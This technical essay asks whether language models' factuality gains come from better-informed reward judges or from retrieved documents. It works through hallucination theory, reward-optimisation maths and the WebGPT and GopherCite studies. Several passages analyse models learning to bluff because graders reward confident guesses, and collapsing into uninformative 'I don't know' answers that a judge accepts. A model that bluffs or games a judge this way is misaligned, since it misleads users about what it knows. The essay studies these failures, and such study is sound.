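# Separating a Better Reward Signal from Added Retrieved Knowledge in Language Model Factuality Gains

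## The rater-limited hypothesis and the two places where retrieval can enter

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first fit it to an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions usefully (post-training). After both stages, models still produce fluent, specific but false statements, commonly called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

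In much of post-training, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a judge grades them. The judge can be a human rater, a program that imitates human raters (a reward model) or an automatic fact-checker. The grade is the reward. Instead of scores, many systems collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label on the better one. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. Because the reward depends only on the judge's grade, a false sentence that the judge took for a true one becomes more probable, just as a true one would.

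Judges have good reason to make that mistake, because checking facts is slow and expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites other researchers' finding that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check a single model-written biography of a well-known person, and that annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000. A rater with less time has to rely largely on how plausible an answer sounds.

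According to the rater-limited hypothesis, feedback-trained models state falsehoods mainly because their raters cannot tell true statements from false ones. The corresponding remedy is to give raters sources. This works only if sources make judgments more accurate and more accurate judgments make the model more truthful. Either condition can fail without the other. For example, a hurried rater may skim the source and keep rewarding confident prose, or a well-informed rater may apply a scoring rule that favours bluffing.

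The word "mainly" makes the hypothesis a claim about the size of the effect, so an experiment in which better grading removes only a tenth of the false statements counts against it. The word "because" also makes it a claim about cause, and better grading can reduce false statements that poor grading did not cause. For example, if an informed judge trains a model to keep quiet about things it never learned, the model makes fewer false statements, but those statements came from gaps in what it had learned.

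### The same documents in two places

Retrieval means fetching documents from a search engine or a text collection. Both the judge and the model can use those documents, which makes the hypothesis harder to test. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system, is a typical example of both uses. The model searched the web before it answered, and the raters who compared its answers could read the passages it had quoted. When such a system makes fewer errors, the cause may be better grading, or the documents may simply have supplied facts the model lacked.

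A grid with two rows and two columns keeps these apart.

| | Model answers without documents (closed-book) | Model answers with documents (open-book) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without sources | Neither | Model only |
| Judge with sources | Judge only | Both |

Comparing "judge only" with "neither" isolates the effect of better grading. The model takes the test closed-book in both cells, so it can use only its parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce from its weights alone. Comparing "model only" with "neither" isolates the effect of added facts. A before-and-after report on a system like WebGPT compares "both" with "neither" and mixes the two effects. Comparing "both" with "model only" shows what the judge's sources add once the model already has documents, but that effect may not be the same in the closed-book column. For example, an informed judge might teach an open-book model to quote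 its documents faithfully, which would not help a closed-book model.

The comparison assumes that the starting model, prompts, scoring rule and final evaluator are the same in every condition. The grid's rows describe only the judge used in training, since the final evaluator always needs an answer key or some other source of truth. A model trained with search but tested without it fits neither column well. If "judge only" turns out no better than "neither", we can't tell whether retrieval failed to improve the judge's verdicts or better verdicts failed to improve the model, unless someone also checked the verdicts against known answers.

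Studies in which only the judge uses retrieval are rare and valuable. In Tian and colleagues' study, an automatic judge compares claims with Wikipedia during training, and the trained model then answers from its weights alone.

Documents can also reach a model by a route that the grid leaves out. A developer can use retrieved text, or an answer someone wrote from it, as a demonstration and train the model to reproduce it. No judge considers the text, and the model cannot consult it when answering. A closed-book test does not exclude this route, because facts in the demonstrations may end up in the model's weights.

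Imitation can also backfire, since a model that copies confident answers may learn the confidence without the facts. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce reference answers. Without retrieval, and averaged over four sets of questions, the share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% and the share of correct ones fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. The two shares after training add up to 100%, so the model had stopped saying "I don't know". It was trained to imitate reference answers, not retrieved passages, so the result applies to the imitation route only by analogy. Kalai and colleagues mention related work by Gekhman and others, in which fine-tuning on new information lowered hallucination at first and raised it later.

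### Rival explanations

The plainest rival to the rater-limited hypothesis is that the model lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues work this out mathematically for a model fresh from pretraining, before any rater has touched it, and they assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$. Now set a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from $E$, and let the model's own probabilities supply the answers: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If that procedure misclassifies a fraction $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the items (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

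$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the above-threshold statements, and Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is small as well. A model whose training data lacked the date can do no better than chance on the quiz. Setting $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ to one half in the formula gives a bound on errors close to one.

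A second theorem ties the error rate to how often facts occur. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound is approximate because it has correction terms, one of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. This term is 0.12 at a million examples and 0.005 at a billion, so the rule of thumb is precise only with a lot of data.

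If the main problem is that the model lacks facts, giving the judge better sources cannot increase the number of correct closed-book answers, at least on held-out facts, which appear nowhere in the training questions. At best, it can turn errors into abstentions, where the model says "I don't know" or leaves the claim out. Giving the model documents, however, should help a great deal.

Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable after post-training, because a model can always abstain. They attribute models' tendency to answer anyway to how they are scored. Right-or-wrong grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed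 use right-or-wrong grading.

The argument assumes a grader that is never mistaken about the truth, which makes it a direct challenge to the rater-limited hypothesis. Give a right-or-wrong judge perfect sources and it will still pay for guesses. The same holds when the model can search, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because guessing still pays whenever the search turns up nothing certain. Their cure is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of a guess is

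$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ an error costs three points, and only a model that is more than 75% sure should speak.

Penalizing errors requires a judge that can spot them, though, so the judge's accuracy still matters under the incentive account. Suppose the judge accepts every true answer but also half of the false ones. With the three-point penalty, a false answer then earns $+1$ half the time and $-3$ the other half. Its average score rises from $-3$ to $-1$, so guessing has a positive expected score above 50% confidence instead of 75%. Kalai and colleagues note that when a language model grades an existing benchmark, it may sometimes score an incorrect bluff as correct.

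The argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is mostly about public benchmarks, which influence the models that companies build and release. In a talk of the same title, co-author Vempala (2025) extends it to training, saying that post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. That is true of any reward that only checks for a correct answer, but less obviously true of human raters, who can prefer an honest refusal when they compare two answers.

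There is some evidence that accuracy scores hide guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but it made almost three times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that scoring caused the errors.

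A more telling experiment uses the same model to answer and to judge. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, independently. Each model then compared its own two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Subtracting the reported net score (correct minus wrong) from the reported accuracy gives the error rates. GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44% to about 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate fell from about 30% to about 20%, and its accuracy from 37% to 34%. No source was consulted to decide which answers to withhold, so a model's own inconsistency could have flagged a good part of its false answers. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would still have scored all four models lower after this improvement.

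Telling a model about the penalty does not fully solve the problem. In the same experiments, with a stated penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the consistency check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Right-or-wrong scoring explains why guessing can improve a model's score, but these models kept guessing even when it lowered their scores.

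Another explanation is that the model has encoded the fact but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded from facts it can recall, across 13 models. Frontier systems such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% even when they reasoned first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. These results seem slightly at odds with the theory of missing facts, but the two need not conflict. The theory concerns details that rarely appear in the training text, such as a birthday mentioned in one obituary, and a test of such details would presumably find many more facts that the models had not encoded.

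If recall is the obstacle, training could raise the number of correct closed-book answers without adding any facts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a process in which the model occasionally produces a correct but improbable answer during training, and the reward makes that answer more probable each time. This works only for facts the model sometimes produces. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites work by Gekhman and others on harder cases, in which a model ranks the correct answer above the wrong ones but never writes it, even over many attempts. The process also needs a judge that recognises the rare correct answer. A recall gain from an informed judge would therefore support the claim that accurate judgments make a model more truthful, but it would leave open whether bad judging had caused the failure.

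### One hundred questions

An accuracy score mixes all these possibilities. In an invented example, five closed-book versions of one model answer the same 100 short questions. The last column is forced-answer accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right when prompted to give its best guess.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct minus wrong | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
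| Before training | 40 | 50 | 10 | −10 | 42 |
| More selective | 40 | 20 | 40 | +20 | 42 |
| Better recall | 55 | 35 | 10 | +20 | 57 |
| Merely cautious | 25 | 15 | 60 | +10 | 42 |
| Always guesses | 42 | 58 | 0 | −16 | 42 |

The second row shows a selectivity gain over the first, with fewer false statements and about the same number of true ones. The third row shows a recall gain over the first, with more true statements drawn from knowledge that the weights already held. Accuracy misses the selectivity gain, since it is 40 in both of the first two rows, and it ranks the model that always guesses above them. The share of attempted answers that are right is no better as a measure. The selective model scores highest at 67%, but the merely cautious model, which has lost 15 true answers and learned nothing, scores 63%, above the 61% of the model with better recall.

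Even a score that penalizes errors can fail to distinguish the selective model from the one with better recall. By default, Wei and colleagues measure truthfulness as correct answers minus wrong ones. This is a sensible summary of how far to trust a model, but the two models tie on it at +20. Forced-answer accuracy separates them, because a model that has only learned when to abstain gets no more answers right when it has to answer every question.

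The hallucination rate can also mislead, because it depends on the denominator. The selective model's 20 wrong answers are 20% of all questions, which is how Wei and colleagues calculate the rate, but 33% of the questions it attempted. For long answers such as biographies, researchers usually count false claims as a share of all the model's claims, and a model can improve that figure by writing less.

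Requiring an answer can also narrow the gap between real models' scores. In the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, a prompt that asked for a best guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's SimpleQA score from 37% to 46% and changed the other three models' scores by at most one point. GPT-5 led Claude by twelve points under ordinary prompting but by only four when both had to answer, so most of the apparent difference in knowledge was a difference in willingness to guess.

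Exact-match grading can miscount correct answers. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but was marked wrong on afterwards, under a grading program that required an exact match with the answer key. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer had the wrong format or too many words. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered correct answers to 90% of the 300 questions. A drop in forced-answer accuracy can thus come from how the answers are phrased, and a rise can come from training that teaches the format the grader accepts.

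The 55 correct answers in the row for better recall could also come from a model that had learned 15 new facts, or from the original model with a search engine. A closed-book test rules out the search engine. To rule out new facts, an experimenter has to test on held-out facts. They can also sample many answers to each question from the model before training and check whether any are correct.

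## What a reward can and cannot add to a model

An informed judge can cut a model's errors without giving it a single new fact. The arithmetic is simplest for one fixed question $x$. Before training, the model gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ (the subscript stands for "reference"), and the judge gives each answer a reward $r(x,y)$. Training searches for new probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximize

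$$J(\pi) = R(\pi) - \beta\, D(\pi) ,$$

where

$$R(\pi) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x), \qquad D(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] .$$

Here $R$ is the average reward and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as the model puts more weight on answers it used to give rarely. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for change, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use this objective with a judge that checks answers against web pages.

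### The optimum

The new probabilities have to add up to one, so the derivation, which *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out in full, attaches a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y \mid x)$ to zero gives

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the old probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ times a factor that contains only $\lambda$ and $\beta$. That last factor is the same for every answer, so all it does is make the total come to one. Call it $1/Z(x)$, and the optimum is

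$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

The optimal model's probabilities are the old ones multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. This optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave whenever β is above zero, as *EXACT* (2026) points out. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control-theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

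An answer with an old probability of zero also has a new probability of zero, because a finite reward can only multiply the old probability by a finite factor. In this strict sense, a reward cannot add an answer that the model could never have given.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and wrongly 70% of the time, and says "I don't know" the other 10%. (Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.) The judge gives 1 to any response that is not false, including "I don't know", and 0 to a false one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

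| Answer | Old probability | Reward | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.20 | 1 | 1.478 | 0.51 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.24 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.917 | 1.00 |

Errors fell by about two thirds, although the judge only graded answers the model wrote itself. Correct answers were twice as common as abstentions both before and after training.

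Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives a shortcut for yes-or-no rewards that makes a handy check. If the old model gives acceptable answers with probability $A$, the new one gives them with probability

$$\mu = \frac{A\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-A) + A\,e^{1/\beta}} .$$

Here $A$ is 0.30 and $\mu$ comes out at 0.76, which matches the table. The effect of a given $\beta$ thus depends on how good the model already was. Dymetman calculates that to get 90% acceptable answers, $\beta$ must be about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and about 0.45 for one that starts at 50%.

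Changing the judge while keeping everything else fixed shows how much the judge's accuracy matters.

| What the judge gives 1 to | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Anything that is not false | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers only | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Anything not false, plus a random half of false answers | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
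| Any confident answer, true or false | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The last judge is the one the rater-limited hypothesis describes. It cannot tell true from false and it penalizes "I don't know", so training with it raises the error rate from 0.70 to 0.77. Training with the judge that accepts anything not false gives an error rate of 0.24 instead. Bad judging caused only 0.07 of the 0.77, because the model was already wrong 70% of the time before any judge had graded it. The difference between the two judges therefore supports the hypothesis less than it appears to.

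Under the judge that rewards only correct answers, the model gives more correct answers (0.65 against 0.51) but also makes more errors (0.31 against 0.24), because it almost never abstains. About 68% of attempted answers are correct under either judge. The judges differ only in how they treat "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues blame that choice for guessing.

### Error-free answers keep their proportions

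The correct answer and "I don't know" kept their ratio in the first example because they earned the same reward. The same goes for any number of answers. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}\right),$$

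and the exponential is 1 whenever the two rewards are equal.

The ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presents this property as a theoretical result about its own reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which is 1 if a response contains no contradiction with the retrieved evidence and 0 otherwise. According to the result, training with Binary RAR makes responses that contain errors less probable while preserving the distribution of error-free responses. "Distribution" has to mean relative distribution here, because in the worked example the probabilities of the correct answer and of "I don't know" both grew by a factor of 2.53, so only their ratio stayed the same.

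Dymetman treats the general case and states the assumptions behind this kind of proof: the old model gives every possible answer some probability, however small; the reward has an upper limit; and training can reach any set of probabilities. Then, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the old model with every rejected answer deleted and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the example, the filtered model would give correct answers two thirds of the time and "I don't know" one third of the time. Of all models that give only acceptable answers, the filtered model is the closest to the old model in KL divergence.

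The result explains how training could remove falsehoods without damaging anything else, but it is weaker than it may seem, partly because "error-free" means only that the judge found no contradiction. If the retrieved pages don't address a false claim, an answer containing it gains as much as a true one.

The rejected answers also keep their old proportions relative to one another. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that this holds for any answers with the same reward. At the optimum, the probability of a biography with one wrong date therefore falls by the same factor as that of a biography with twenty.

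Answers can also get shorter, even though the error-free ones keep their proportions. Suppose a model writes biographies of 5 claims half the time and of 20 claims the other half, and each claim has an independent 95% chance of being true. About 77% of the short biographies contain no error, compared with 36% of the long ones. If training removes every biography with an error and keeps the rest in proportion, 68% of the remaining biographies are short. This is consistent with the theorem, because long error-free biographies were already rarer than short ones before training.

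### When the penalty is very small

Without a penalty, a model that says "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score from a judge that accepts any answer that isn't false. The penalty lowers that model's score. In the worked example, with $\beta = 0.5$, a model that always abstains scores −0.15 on the full objective, compared with 0.30 for the old model and about 0.54 for the optimum.

With $\beta = 0.001$, the value that Chen and colleagues chose for the larger of their two models, the margin almost disappears. The filtered model scores 0.9988 and the model that always abstains scores 0.9977. A difference this small gives little guidance to a training process that works from noisy samples.

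Dymetman argues that training then pushes the model towards whatever acceptable behaviour is easiest to produce, and demonstrates this with a toy model small enough to compute exactly. The model writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the judge accepts a string if its last symbol equals its first. The model's choice of last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot follow the rule in general, but it can write the same symbol three times. At $\beta = 0.1$ it wrote 0, 0, 0 in 97% of cases. The filtered model would have put about 49% of its probability on six other acceptable strings, which the toy model almost never wrote. When $\beta$ was small, the toy model still collapsed after the restriction was removed, even though it could then have matched the filtered model exactly.

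For a judge of factuality, "I don't know" is rather like the string of zeros, because it fits after any question and is never false. Very short answers are similar, and Chen and colleagues found their model giving uninformative short answers in a test with $\beta$ at 0.001. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, which seems right, since a three-symbol toy is much simpler than a language model. Still, the argument means that the theorem on error-free answers cannot by itself show that a trained model kept its true statements, so researchers have to count them.

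### Rare correct answers

The formula's case of exactly zero probability almost never occurs in a real model. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, language models usually give every word fragment some probability, although the probability of a whole answer can be astronomically small. An answer of 20 fragments, each with probability 0.001, has probability $10^{-60}$. With $\beta = 0.001$, a reward of 1 multiplies its weight by about $10^{434}$, so if this is the only answer that earns a reward, the formula makes it practically certain. No training run will reach that result, because the number of samples limits what a reward can bring out in practice. The judge can reward only answers that the model has produced, and nobody can draw $10^{60}$ samples.

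A correct answer with probability 0.001 is within reach. The chance that 800 samples contain it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{800} \approx 0.55 .$$

This is the question's expected pass@800, where pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. One correct sample is enough to start the process described in *Beyond Reasoning*, in which training gradually makes a rare correct answer more common.

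Chen and colleagues train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If all the answers score alike, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose each group has eight answers and only correct ones earn a reward. A question with a success rate of 0.001 then gives no signal in about 99% of groups. In the rare group with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.4. The 800 samples correspond to 100 groups of eight, which is a lot for one question but not impossible.

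Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse this barrier mathematically in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. They find that training only on whether the final answer is correct is inefficient when the starting model has a negligible chance of producing the right answer, and that feedback on intermediate steps can overcome this problem. Recalling a one-word fact involves hardly any intermediate steps to grade, so such feedback probably matters more for mathematics than for recalling birthdays.

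Whether a rare answer becomes common also depends on which other responses the judge rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a judge that rewards only correct answers, the formula raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to about 0.96. If the judge also rewards "I don't know", and the model already says that 10% of the time, abstentions remain a hundred times as common as the correct answer, so the correct answer's probability can never exceed 1%. A judge that accepts abstention is therefore well suited to improving selectivity, while one that rewards only correct answers is better for improving recall.

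### How verdicts can teach facts

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, and a demonstration that contains the date supplies them all. A verdict on a guessed date usually supplies far less than one bit, because most guesses are wrong and ruling out one date in 365 gives only about 0.004 bits. Finer grades can carry more, up to about 3.5 bits for a score from 0 to 10, but a single grade cannot convey the contents of a biography, even if the judge read it before grading.

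A reward can teach a model a new fact because training involves many verdicts. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and guesses dates at random. Each guess has a probability of $1/365$ of being right, so over 800 guesses the model hits the right date at least once with probability 0.89. The reward can then make that date more common in the model's answers, and the model will have learned the fact from the judge without seeing a document. A closed-book test would still show it producing a date that it did not know before.

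This complicates one of the checks for new knowledge, which was to sample many answers from the model before training and see whether any are correct. Guessing alone would produce a correct birthday somewhere among 800 samples. The check is informative only if the correct answer appears more often than chance would predict, which is easier to show for an unusual surname than for a date or a multiple-choice question with four options.

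Testing on held-out facts avoids this problem. Any number of verdicts on one person's birthday contain no information about an unrelated person's birthday. If a model gives more correct closed-book answers about people who appear nowhere in the training questions, it cannot have learned those answers from the judge's verdicts. The facts must have been in the weights already, or the grading must have changed, as happens when a model merely learns the expected format. The training and test questions must test different facts, not just use different wording. For example, a model could learn the answer to the test question "Which novel did this author write?" from verdicts on the training question "Who wrote this novel?"

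### Shared weights

The formula does not apply to held-out questions. It assumes that each question has its own set of probabilities, which the judge's verdicts on that question can adjust without affecting other questions. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so every update also changes its answers to questions that nobody graded. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they trained on prompts from ordinary chatbot users and tested on separate sets of factual questions.

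The judge's verdicts cannot have shown the model which of its candidate answers to a new question is right. They may have taught it to abstain when it is in a state that used to precede errors, and that habit can carry over to new questions. Two invented held-out questions show how much the habit can help.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
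| Familiar question, after | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Obscure question, before | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Obscure question, after | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

Over the two questions together, wrong answers fall by about two thirds and correct ones by about 5%. On the obscure question, however, correct and wrong answers fall by the same factor, so if the model had to answer, it would be right exactly as often as before. In the original worked example, where the judge had graded that question, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 22% to 68%. A model can therefore become more selective on held-out facts with only some internal sign of unreliability, but it needs better recall to raise its forced-answer accuracy on them.

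Training can also do harm, because a model uses the same weights for different tasks. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds that post-training can make models lose some earlier abilities while improving others, with larger improvements after training in reasoning than after training to follow instructions. A change of a few points in forced-answer accuracy could therefore come from the extra training itself rather than from the judge's access to sources. Separating these effects requires a second model, trained for just as long on the same questions by a judge without sources, because a comparison with the untrained model would measure both effects together.

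## WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow: raters and model with the same sources

Like OpenAI's WebGPT, DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow (both 2022) let the model search the web and showed raters the passages it had found. None of the three teams trained a second model on ratings from people who saw no sources, so the effect of showing raters the sources has to be inferred from other comparisons.

### WebGPT

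In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. When it stopped browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer with the quotes in its context. It learned to use the browser by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

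Raters then compared pairs of answers, each shown with its quotes. They checked whether a reliable quote or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. They then chose the answer that was more useful overall, giving most weight to whether it contained unsupported information. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

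The team trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons to score an answer together with its quotes. If one answer scores $d$ points more than another, the predicted probability that raters prefer it is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 73% for a one-point lead. The team then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring browsing and answers more probable, with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. They also used the scores in best-of-64, which required no further training. The model answered each question 64 times, and the team kept the highest-scoring answer.

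Raters preferred the largest best-of-64 model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Neither figure fits in the grid, because both comparisons are with people. The team hid the citations from raters in the Reddit evaluation, but the reward model had learned from raters who saw the quotes.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the same model answered truthfully 75% of the time, and both truthfully and informatively 54% of the time. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. GPT-3 could not browse, and nobody had trained it on these ratings, so this is a comparison of "both" with "neither". (The scoring differed too, since people graded WebGPT and an automatic metric graded GPT-3.)

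Another experiment shows why such a comparison is not evidence about the reward. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on 256 questions from TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. One version saw only the question, while the other also saw an answer from a WebGPT model trained only by imitation. The first got 58.7% right and the second 69.5%. On questions that shared neither wording nor answers with the training set, the scores were 39.0% and 52.4%. The team had used a reward model to decide how long the imitation training should last, but not to train the browsing model or to pick its answers. A browser and demonstrations can therefore produce a gain of 11 to 13 points without any training on reward scores.

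A comparison can isolate the effect of the reward only if both models have the browser. In WebGPT's comparisons of this kind, raters preferred best-of-64 to plain imitation 68% of the time, and reinforcement learning to plain imitation 58% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 reward-model points. Doubling the number of demonstrations added only about 0.13 points, so the reward clearly improved the answers according to the raters.

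The models in these comparisons had the same access to the browser, but they could visit different pages. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, which Nakano and colleagues offer as one reason best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. They also found that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, so better searching probably explains only part of the gain.

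A bigger problem is that the imitation-trained model had not learned from any judge's grades. The 68% and 58% therefore show that ratings helped, but not that the quotes made the ratings better, because raters without quotes might have produced much the same improvement. Preference is also only a loose measure of truth. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, but did not test this directly because their raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. The rater-limited hypothesis predicts this difficulty. However, they based their belief partly on earlier work in which retrieval reduced hallucination, and that work concerns the documents given to the model, not those given to raters.

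### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to give a short claim, the title of a web page and a word-for-word quote from that page. The system sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged and passed text from the results to the model.

Raters saw the claim, the title and the quote, and were instructed to use nothing else. They marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better of two answers. The team trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons, 5,817 of which it had built from a fact-checking dataset. Like the raters, the model received the quote but not the rest of the page.

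The main results are the shares of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

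The first two rows are a cleaner test of the reward than anything in WebGPT. GopherCite does not write its own search queries, so training could not change what the search returned. Reinforcement learning produced twelve more good answers in each set of questions. The 90% intervals extend about 7.5 points either way and overlap, so neither set is convincing alone, but both show the same gain. The best-of-64 rows are a less clean test because a single answer uses one retrieved page, while 64 attempts rotate through all of them.

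Raters' judgments shaped even the model in the first row. For the imitation stage, Menick and colleagues had Gopher write candidate answers and kept only those that raters marked plausible and supported. The table therefore compares two ways of using informed judgments, and it may understate their total contribution. The measure also scores the claim and the quote together, so a model could improve its score by finding a better quote for the same claim.

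The reward model also helped decide when to abstain. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of Natural Questions items with the lowest reward scores, more than 90% of the remaining answers were plausible and supported, up from 80%. Ranking answers by the probability the language model gave them worked less well, so the reward scores contained information about support that those probabilities lacked.

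### Supported and true

On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Other raters compared the claims alone with the dataset's correct and incorrect answers, and found only 22.4% truthful. The original Gopher, answering closed-book, scored 31.0%.

Most of Gopher's lead came from truthful but uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment", which made up about 10% of its answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's. GopherCite scored 22.2% on answers that were both truthful and informative, and Gopher scored 21.2%. Giving sources to both the model and the raters, rather than to neither, therefore brought almost no improvement in this comparison.

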